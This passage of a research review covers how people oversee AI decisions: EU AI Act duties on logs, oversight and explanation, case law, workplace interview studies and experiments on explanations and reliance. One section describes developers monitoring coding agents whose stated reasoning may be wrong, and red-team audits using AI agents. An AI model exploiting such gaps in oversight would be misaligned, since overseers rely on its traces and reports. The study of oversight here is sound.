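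Articles 72 and 86 are not in the postponed sections, so they have formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The two articles therefore probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. They once had to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to support the development of that knowledge, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The stricter rule for overseers of high-risk systems is unchanged. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's text, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

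### Logs that may fall short of an audit trail

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Much of this concerns patterns across many cases, so the logs provide data for trend summaries as well as records of single cases.

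The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. The maker of a CT tool has to work out which events are relevant.

The result could contain much less than the audit trail in the invented case. The tool might log the scan's arrival, the score of 0.87 and the move up the worklist, while the radiologist's rejection and her reason, "calcification", are stored in the hospital's reporting software. Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to join the two records. It also does not expressly require the maker to store the explanation as the radiologist saw it, which Tomsett and colleagues thought examiners would need. A compliance officer could therefore receive everything Article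 12 mentions and still be unable to reconstruct the decision.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may change it. Six months seems short for a medical tool. If the man's family complained after nine months that the hospital had missed a bleed, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might have none left to examine.

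### What the radiologist must be able to understand

The maker first informs the hospital through the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to include the tool's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If the maker knows that calcium deposits cause false flags, or that accuracy falls on one type of scanner, the instructions should include that. When appropriate, they must also include the tool's performance for specific groups of patients.

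The duty to explain single outputs is looser. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps deployers interpret that output, but both only "where applicable". A maker could plausibly comply without a heatmap or a counterfactual explanation if the hospital could interpret and use the score properly by other means. The rule therefore allows for the possibility, raised by Fok and Weld's review, that accuracy figures help as much as explanations do. However, Article 13 covers what the hospital receives, so someone there still has to pass the figures on to the radiologist on the night shift.

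Article 14 deals with the overseer directly. The maker must supply the tool in such a way that she can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation methods available
- decide not to use the tool, or override its output
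- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares this list with the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. The radiologist therefore faces the errors that the provider's tests did not remove, which may well be hard to spot.

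The provision on automation bias comes closest to addressing overreliance, but it is weak because being aware of a bias is different from resisting it. A maker could put a warning on the screen and train every radiologist to know it, and they could still accept wrong flags as often as before. The wording of Article 14 also doesn't clearly rule out an interpretation aid that, like the explanation in the invented test, makes radiologists accept more advice, both right and wrong.

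An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the override button works and that staff attended the training. But to learn whether oversight works, the inspector would need something like Schemmer and colleagues' two-step test, which Article 14 does not prescribe.

The Act's firmest protection against overreliance is a procedure for remote biometric identification, under which a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. No equivalent rule covers the CT tool, so a single radiologist may accept a flag.

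### Monitoring after sale

The clinical safety officer gets the least from the Act. No article requires the maker to send her a monthly table. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool according to the maker's instructions for use, so the quality of its monitoring depends partly on those instructions. She can count entries in the logs, but she has to design the summary herself.

If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the hospital would have to judge whether the jump in rejections on scanner B is reason enough. It could reasonably read the rejected cases before deciding, but could not reasonably wait for another month's figures.

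Article 72, the Act's clearest call for trend data, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can judge whether it still complies. Providers that already monitor a product under medical device law may build this duty into their existing monitoring system.

The two duties leave a practical gap, because the maker needs the hospital's final diagnoses to count missed bleeds but may not receive them. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and under Article 26 deployers must inform providers "where relevant". A maker could therefore know exactly how many scans its tool flagged each month without knowing much about how many bleeds it missed.

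The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template and describes the new one as voluntary, to give providers more flexibility. Two providers will probably report performance differently as a result, which would make it hard for a hospital that uses both tools to compare them.

### What an affected person must be told

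Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading an AI ranking, a list of the factors behind the ranking would cover only part of this. The applicant also needs to know how the recruiter used the ranking, and the employer needs an audit trail to explain that.

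The man with the head injury probably has no such right, because medical devices come under Annex I. He might have one if a court treated reordering the worklist as emergency patient triage, which Annex III lists.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the article's practical effect. The main overlap is with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. That right mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 probably adds most where a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

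In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR right requires, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Vienna court hearing the dispute thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

The Court of Justice instead requires an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step does this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that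 a counterfactual explanation could suffice, telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

A small invented formula shows the difference. Suppose a firm accepts anyone who scores at least 620 on

$$S = 600 + 0.02\,I - 45\,L - 30\,M$$

where *I* is monthly income in euros, *L* the number of late payments and *M* the number of house moves in three years. A customer who earns €1,800, has never paid late and has supposedly moved once scores 606. She could work that out only if she also knew the values the firm had entered, and a real formula might have hundreds of terms. The counterfactual explanation is that without the move she would have scored 636 and the firm would have accepted her. If she has not moved, she can now point to the error. If she has, she can object that moving house says little about whether she pays her bills.

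Under the ruling, a company that considers part of the information a trade secret must still hand that part to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to meet a similar standard and enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Both the ruling and the paper focus on contesting a decision already made. An explanation that works well for that purpose may still do little for a radiologist who has to decide whether to follow advice.

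### Process and outcome in the UK guidance

The UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance separates process-based from outcome-based explanations, a distinction that fits the roles well. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation governed the system properly while designing and using it. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one result in plain language, including how any human reviewer contributed.

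For the man's scan, the process account might cover how the maker tested version 3.2 and who at the hospital approved it. The outcome account would cover the bright spot and why the radiologist rejected the flag. A compliance officer would mostly want the process account, and the patient would mostly want the outcome account. However, a hospital could follow its approval process perfectly and still use a tool that misreads calcium.

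The regulator put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act, which changed the UK rules on automated decisions, became law in June 2025. The distinction remains useful, but the 2020 text is not a settled statement of organisations' duties.

### Banks and their supervisors

Financial supervisors start from model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or misjudges its position because a model is wrong or misused. In *Managing Explanations*, a September 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues found that existing model risk guidelines seldom mention explainability. It is implicit in rules on documentation, validation, monitoring and independent review. Banks may struggle to meet these rules when they use complex AI models, especially ones bought from an outside firm.

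Under their proposal, a bank might use a model that nobody can fully explain if the model performs better and the bank manages the risks. When a model helps set the capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of exposure or impose an output floor, a minimum below which the model cannot push the capital requirement. A floor limits the damage from a wrong output even if no overseer recognises the error.

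The best-known US guidance, SR 11-7, also relied on more than explanation. The Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued it in 2011, and it asked banks to assess whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The hospital's table of rejected flags lacks the comparison with outcomes. US regulators reportedly replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, so it is useful here as an example of an approach but may not state the current rules. A bank that uses a language model would need to check whether the replacement covers generative AI.

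## What overseers say they need: interviews and workplace studies

Laws describe what an overseer should receive, and researchers have asked people at work what they would use and, in a few cases, watched them try it. The studies had only four to 18 participants, so they can't establish how common a view is. They are more useful for learning what a job involves, such as what a loan officer has to tell a refused customer, or how little of an AI agent's log a programmer reads.

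### Staff who have to explain the AI's decision

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the AI system they used.

The five finance workers dealt with automated underwriting, software that approves or refuses loans. They did not make the decisions, but customers asked them for the reasons. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances. The system had approved one and refused the other, and he could not explain why.

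Lee and colleagues call such a worker the "explainer-of-record". These workers need an explanation they can pass on, one that gives the factors behind the refusal and the changes that might reverse it. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that the EU Court of Justice thought could suffice. When the finance workers sketched their own explanations later in the session, they wrote them for the customer.

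They also wanted to be able to act on decisions they thought wrong, which no explanation makes possible. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, where they thought the system had missed the context. They had little opportunity to record that context or change the result. A better explanation would make such decisions easier to defend, but wouldn't help the managers correct them. Customers hold the managers to account, but they are hardly overseers in Gaube and colleagues' sense because they can't intervene.

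The six healthcare workers, by contrast, made the final decision themselves. One of them, a radiologist, used a detection tool much like the one in the invented hospital. He wanted it to warn him when it might be less reliable at detecting a bleed, for instance because the slices were too thick, the head was at an unusual angle or the scan did not resemble the training data. Several participants also wanted to see the alternatives the system had considered. A heatmap provides neither the warnings nor the alternatives, because it shows only where the tool found evidence.

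The same radiologist complained that experts and trainees see identical screens. Experts in the study wanted a brief signal they could compare with their own reading, while less experienced staff needed a longer rationale to learn from. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which covers robots at nuclear sites and in other settings, argues for brevity on safety grounds, because too much detail could delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment.

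The management group included crew members at chain outlets, where a scheduling system assigned their shifts and stations. One of them wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the system favoured faster workers but could not check. He needed the allocation rules and a record of assignments over time, because an explanation of one day's assignment would not have settled the question. Such a record is close to a trend summary, a format that designers usually intend for managers.

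A recruiting director in this group described a pressure that could lead to overreliance whatever the screen displays. Once the AI has made a recommendation, he said, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." A hospital may create the same pressure if it asks radiologists to justify rejecting the AI's flags but not accepting them. The invented audit trail has this imbalance, because it records a reason only for the rejection.

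### People who watch several systems

The clinical safety officer in the running example has a counterpart in manufacturing, the "model manager", who monitors several AI systems used for quality control in factories. In *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?*, Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2023) studied what people in this role need. They built a mock-up of a monitoring screen and took ten participants through it.

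The mock-up follows one incident through five views:

1. A list of incidents gives the customer, the machine, the severity and the person responsible.
2. The symptom is a fall in the model's F1 score from 61% to 37%. (The F1 score is a single figure that drops when a model misses more cases or raises more false alarms.)
3. The suggested cause is a change of soldering paste on the production line. Two charts, aligned in time, show the change of paste and the fall in the score.
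4. The suggested actions come with the time each would take, the expected return and the people who would have to help.
5. A final view shows whether the action worked.

Degen and colleagues conclude that working through such a chain of causes is an effective way to find out what a particular group of users needs explained. They separate explanations in factory terms (somebody changed the paste) from explanations in AI terms (the model's inputs no longer resemble its training data). They also add "actionability" to the qualities of a good explanation, meaning that the explanation helps the reader take the next step.

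This design combines formats that most role schemes keep apart. For the jump in rejected flags on scanner B, a similar screen would show the monthly rejection rate above a timeline of software updates and scanner settings, suggest a cause, and later show whether fixing it had brought the rate down. That seems much more useful to a safety officer than a table alone. But two events can coincide on a timeline without one causing the other, and the chart might obscure that. The participants chose the views that best helped them understand, trust and act on an incident in which the suggested remedy works, so the study does not show how they would fare if the top suggestion were wrong.

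### Auditors and the people who receive their findings

Rebstadt, Remark and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Personalized Explanations for AI Systems*, interviewed seven experienced financial auditors in Germany. They might use AI to look for fraud in companies' accounts, and others later inspect their work.

The researchers drew 18 requirements related to explanation from the interviews. All seven auditors said that auditors must be able to use the system, that an outside expert must be able to understand it, and that it must meet existing documentation rules. Only three asked to see how the variables interact, although much explanation software focuses on such details. The auditors seem to have been thinking mainly about whether their file would pass review, and for that they need a stored record at least as much as insight into the model.

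Rebstadt and colleagues then built a model of the roles involved and refined it with focus groups of auditors and IT experts. They suggest that regulators and a firm's policy department need an explanation of the whole AI model, while auditors under time pressure might do better with SHAP values for a single case. However, their account of what regulators need comes from auditors. They also left testing whether tailored explanations help to a later prototype, and they cite earlier work in which personalising explanations did not necessarily help users.

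The interviews predate the AI Act, and none of the requirements referred to a rule written for AI. In newer interviews, people in finance gave compliance similar weight. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), an exploratory study, found that accuracy and compliance were non-negotiable, while ease of understanding determined whether people could use a system and defend its results. It recommends involving compliance officers early in a model's development, when they can still influence what the system records and explains.

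*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied audits in which human auditors, helped by AI agents, tried to provoke harmful or faulty outputs from generative AI. Four practitioners responsible for acting on such findings then worked through the audit records while thinking aloud. Beyond a summary of the failures, they wanted to know which areas the audit had covered, how the auditors and agents had produced each finding, and whether an attack would still work after a fix. They also saw the auditing agents as systems that someone has to maintain and evaluate.

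Four people is a very small group, but their questions are hard to dismiss. Suppose an audit of the head CT tool reports nine scans on which the tool mistook calcium for blood. The hospital can do little with that number unless it knows whether the auditors tried ten such scans or a thousand, and which version of the tool they tested. After an update, the hospital would also need those nine scans to test the tool again. An audit trail of the tool's daily use contains none of this, so the audit needs a separate trail.

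### People who did not ask for explanations

For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. All but two had worked in more than one role. The researchers turned the results into a "Playbook" of what different stakeholders want explained, whom they need access to, and what developers should be careful about.

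The researchers had expected all participants to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. That count is approximate because the answers were open-ended, and just three people explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI works. This lack of interest is more striking because the consent form had told participants that the aim was to tailor explanations to their needs, which invites requests.

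Most of them did want to understand the system, though often not its algorithm. They asked what data had gone into it and whether the data it now received resembled its training data. They wanted to know how it fails and misleads as much as how it works, and to see cases near the limits of its competence. Many preferred to change an input and see what happened rather than read a prepared explanation. Five said the explanations they received were always too shallow or too detailed.

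They also wanted access to people. Several had sought out engineers, and one used to sit beside a developer and ask "dumb questions". A radiologist puzzled by a run of false flags might learn more from ten minutes on the phone with the tool's maker than from another heatmap. The Playbook therefore lists access to trusted engineers and vendors alongside explanations. But the next radiologist will have no record of the call unless somebody writes down the answer.

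Participants spoke more often about other people's need to understand AI than about their own. Some had to brief a commander or train new users, so they needed to understand the system well enough to explain it, much like the bankers. Asking managers what their staff need is therefore risky, because a manager may sincerely request explanations that the staff would ignore.

### Software developers and their agents

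Software agents plan a task, use tools and change files with little supervision, and they leave an agent trace, a step-by-step record of what they did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee such agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight work:

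| Form | What developers do | What makes it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A priori control, before the task | Write standing instructions; list things the agent must never delete | They know little about how the agent works |
| Co-planning, before the agent starts | Draft a plan with the agent; split the task into small, testable parts | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
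| Real-time monitoring, while it works | Glance at logs and stated reasoning; stop the agent | The stated reasoning may be wrong; a straying agent is hard to redirect |
| Post hoc review, afterwards | Read the changed code; run tests | There is a lot of unfamiliar code, and every fix calls for another review |

Half of this work happens before the agent has produced anything to explain. Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately read the agents' reasoning. They noticed problems from cruder signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because developers gave their agents small tasks, which finish quickly and are easier to check at the end. The same habits might be much riskier with an agent that works alone for hours.

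Developers also took shortcuts in the final review. They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They spot-checked by skimming summaries, file lists or function names. They tended to trust the agent when the technology was unfamiliar. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the agents agreed.

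Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary because nobody could read everything, but add that some may carry risks that need reducing. Relying on the plan seems the weakest shortcut. A plan records what the agent was supposed to do, so a developer who checks only that is like a compliance officer who reads the hospital's procedure manual instead of the audit trail. Tests are better evidence because they run the code, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. One developer did read and approve every line when the code belonged to a larger system. Interviews cannot show how many errors each approach lets through, but they do show that people may not read a complete trace.

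### Oversight as daily work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people an oversight task before asking what they needed. Twelve experienced graders from psychology and computer science, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. Although the researchers told them to oversee the system, most began to grade every answer themselves and compare marks, which they later said was inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout, saying it looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits.

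Regrading makes the overseer form an independent judgement, as Schemmer and colleagues' two-step test requires, but it takes as long as grading without AI. The groups preferred to check a subset, such as answers with full or zero marks, unusual answers, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Each of these choices misses some errors. One participant found it more pleasant to look only for unfair fails, but a grader who does this will overlook undeserved passes.

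The researchers derived four requirements from the discussions: a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decision process, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. The groups then designed paper interfaces. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer because it would draw people back into regrading. Leaving it out might suit exam marking, where someone can correct a result later, but it would be a poor choice for the head CT tool, where each flag needs a prompt decision.

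A workshop lasts a few hours, and oversight can go on for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They had enough freedom and the workload was manageable, but they found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything. In week nine the researchers introduced six changes:

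| Change | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for choosing conversations | Variety and control | Worked well; tutors could concentrate on the more interesting ones |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | Created a "sense of community" |
| Inbox with feedback on tutors' comments | Skill | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' comments | Visible effect | Welcome, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
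| Saving conversations for later | Control and a lighter load | Little use for that purpose; one tutor saved cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Contact with students | Largely failed, because students were anonymous and could not reply |

After the changes, all but one tutor rated their sense of mastery higher. They still doubted that their comments mattered, with good reason, since the comments had changed the assistant only once in three months. Improving the interface cannot solve this problem if the organisation seldom acts on what its overseers report. The hospital's radiologists would face the same problem if they explained why they rejected flags but never heard whether anyone had used their explanations.

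The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One wanted more guidance "so that we are all on the same page". Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that the teaching team or another responsible body has to set it. Without a standard, nobody can count the overseers' errors. If two radiologists disagree about whether the tool should flag tiny, harmless bleeds, a more detailed explanation of the score will not settle it.

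Some tutors valued the task because it taught them things, including how the assistant answers. The researchers worry that people who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards. Making oversight more instructive could therefore make it more pleasant but less independent. The study tested neither this nor whether the new interface helped tutors notice more of the assistant's mistakes.

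### Why a request is weak evidence of a benefit

Hoffman and colleagues call their participants' requests "desirements", meaning functions that workers wish they had and believe would improve their work. They treat these as pointers to problems, not as finished solutions. For example, the radiologist's request for a warning about thick slices shows that he has to find bleeds on scans of uneven quality and can't tell from his tool whether to trust it on a particular scan. Both facts would be worth knowing even if the warning turned out to be useless.

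He has never compared his own decisions with and without the warning, so he cannot know whether it improves them. It might make radiologists reject more flags on thick-slice scans, including correct ones. In the invented two-step test, the tool was right in 20 of the 30 disputed cases. If the warning raised RSR from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowered RAIR from 0.60 to 0.45, the radiologists would keep two more correct judgements against bad advice but miss three corrections they would otherwise have made. They would make one fewer correct decision overall, though they might still be pleased with the warning.

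Interviewing more people would not close this gap. Researchers often stop when further interviews add nothing new, as *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* did after its interviews in spring 2024. That suggests the list of views is fairly complete for the kind of person interviewed. But if every radiologist asks for the same warning, the researchers have learned only that it is popular and still don't know whether it helps.

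Requests also change with experience. None of the eight tutors mentioned contact with fellow tutors in their first workshop, but after they had used the sharing page it became one of the things they valued most. Yet all but one of them then rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so, perhaps because the page had made them notice what was missing. A designer who relied on the first workshop would have had no reason to include the page, and the final ratings might have led them to remove it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to find out what users need explained, and calls for in-depth studies of real projects.

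## Controlled experiments on explanations of single AI decisions

Researchers test whether an explanation improves decisions by comparing the decisions people make with and without it. Most participants are not professionals. They identify birds in photographs, assess loan applications or judge the prices of used cars, one case at a time, so the results apply mainly to real-time oversight.

### Choosing the control group

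In the standard design, each participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers randomize whether the advice comes with an explanation. Some researchers skip the first answer, which is closer to ordinary work, but then they cannot compute RAIR, the share of a person's initial errors that they correct, or RSR, the share of their initial right answers that they keep.

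Casolin and colleagues used the full design with 274 people, who identified the species in 12 bird photographs using reference pictures. The AI was right about seven of the 12. The researchers chose that rate because it was close to how well people had done alone in pilot studies, so nobody could do well just by following all the AI's advice. Participants learned their scores only at the end, so they couldn't use them to work out how accurate the AI was during the test.

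The control group should receive the AI's advice without an explanation. Suppose radiologists read 70% of difficult scans correctly on their own, 80% with the tool's advice and 81% with the advice and an explanation. A study that compared radiologists who received both with those working alone would report an improvement of 11 percentage points, only one of which came from the explanation. The 11-point figure is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to switch the explanations on.

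Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI in experiments where it explained itself. But the gain is measured against people who had no AI, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having a better AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

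### The average effect of adding an explanation

An early meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions alone. It covered only nine articles, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Haag pooled three times as many, 27 articles reporting 33 studies, and made both comparisons:

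| Advice with explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Advice alone, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Advice alone, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

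The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. In the used-car experiment described below, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in every 100, and 0.52 means about six more. With an effect of 0.09, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people who had the advice alone, where 50% would mean no difference. If radiologists are right about 80% of the time, a hospital would need roughly 25,000 readings with explanations and as many without to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point in accuracy.

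Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for instance at how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in the 17 studies at low risk, 0.11 in the 12 with some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. The low-risk average is not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The standard for low risk was also fairly lenient, since a study could meet it without having published an analysis plan in advance.

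Of the three types of explanation, only feature attribution has an effect that differs clearly from zero. This does not show that it is the best type, because its estimate is more precise than the estimates for the other two, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

Most experiments seem to have found little effect, whatever the task. Five of the 68 comparisons with advice alone accounted for most of the disagreement between results, and when Haag removed them, the remaining results clustered closely around an effect of 0.10. This is some evidence against the possibility, which cognitive fit theory leaves open, that large effects on different tasks cancel out in this average. However, the five could have involved the rare tasks where an explanation makes a real difference. The analysis also counts only correct decisions, so it would not detect an explanation that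 increased people's acceptance of right and wrong advice equally.

### People with AI against the better of the two

A stricter test compares a person who has an AI's help with whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The combination did better than the best of the two alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense, because someone who overrides a more accurate AI without being able to spot its errors will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the 2026 analysis, which covers almost entirely different papers, the shortfall was 0.35.

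Explanations did not close the gap in the 2024 data. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this may be because participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies in that data and found that the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback.

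Feedback seemed to matter most when people also had explanations. When people had both, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31, with an interval that excludes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn what an explanation reveals about the AI's reliability. For example, a radiologist who sees 50 heatmaps and later learns which flags were right might notice that the tool is usually wrong when the bright area touches the skull.

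The idea that explanations help more when people also receive feedback is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The favourable figure comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have used easier tasks or better explanations. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a hospital, where the confirmed diagnosis may reach the radiologist days later or not at all.

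### Higher accuracy without better judgement

In the invented hospital test, accuracy rose because the radiologists followed the tool more often. The same thing happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 study in which 240 people decided whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right about 75% of them. One group saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or all of these:

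| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The bottom row, which the paper calls "appropriate reliance", is ordinary accuracy. Participants with the fuller display were right more often because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Anyone who followed every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, well above either group.

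As in the hospital test, the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow right advice at a rate *F* and reject wrong advice at a rate *R*, the share of correct decisions is

$$aF + (1-a)R$$

The fuller display raised *F* by 9.6 points and lowered *R* by 8.4. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the display would reduce their accuracy when the AI was right in fewer than about 47% of cases. An AI might well be that inaccurate on a difficult subset of cases, such as small bright spots on scanner B, even when it does well overall.

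Most of the harm seems to have come from the separate verdicts. The explanations barely changed how often people rejected wrong advice. Showing the separate verdicts lowered that rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, and the fall was concentrated in cases where the two verdicts agreed, from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, people behaved much as they did when they couldn't see the conflict. They may not have known how to interpret it, since the screen didn't indicate whether a conflict was a warning.

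Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why people follow wrong advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Those who found the AI's reasoning clear also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the result. Both views were associated with more switches to wrong answers, but when the analysis controlled for them, participants who found the reasoning clearer made fewer such switches.

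So clarity may help people scrutinise advice while also making them feel they don't need to. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, because participants reported their attitudes after making their decisions. The explanations correlated only weakly with wrong switches (0.105), which could be chance in a sample of this size.

### Highlighted factors and similar examples

Most of these experiments use feature attribution. Casolin and colleagues also tested examples, in the form of the two training photographs that the AI treated as most similar to the bird in question. A fourth group saw those photographs with the important areas highlighted:

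| | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Feature attribution | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation was clearly better than advice alone on either measure of reliance. People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, corrected more of their own errors than people who saw feature attributions, but they also gave up more right answers than people who had the advice alone. Final accuracy was similar across the four groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed this pattern.

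These percentages are averages of each participant's RAIR and RSR. Pooling all the cases, as in the invented hospital test, gives some people more weight. For example, someone who makes many first errors has a large influence on a pooled RAIR. Averaging has a weakness too, because anyone who never disagreed with the AI counts as 50% on both measures.

In the second part of the experiment, participants looked at explanations for four new photographs and guessed which species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people who saw examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw feature attributions. Examples thus passed a version of the prediction test for faithful explanations, but they also made people less able to resist the AI's errors, so helping people predict an AI's answer evidently doesn't ensure that they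 can judge whether it is right.

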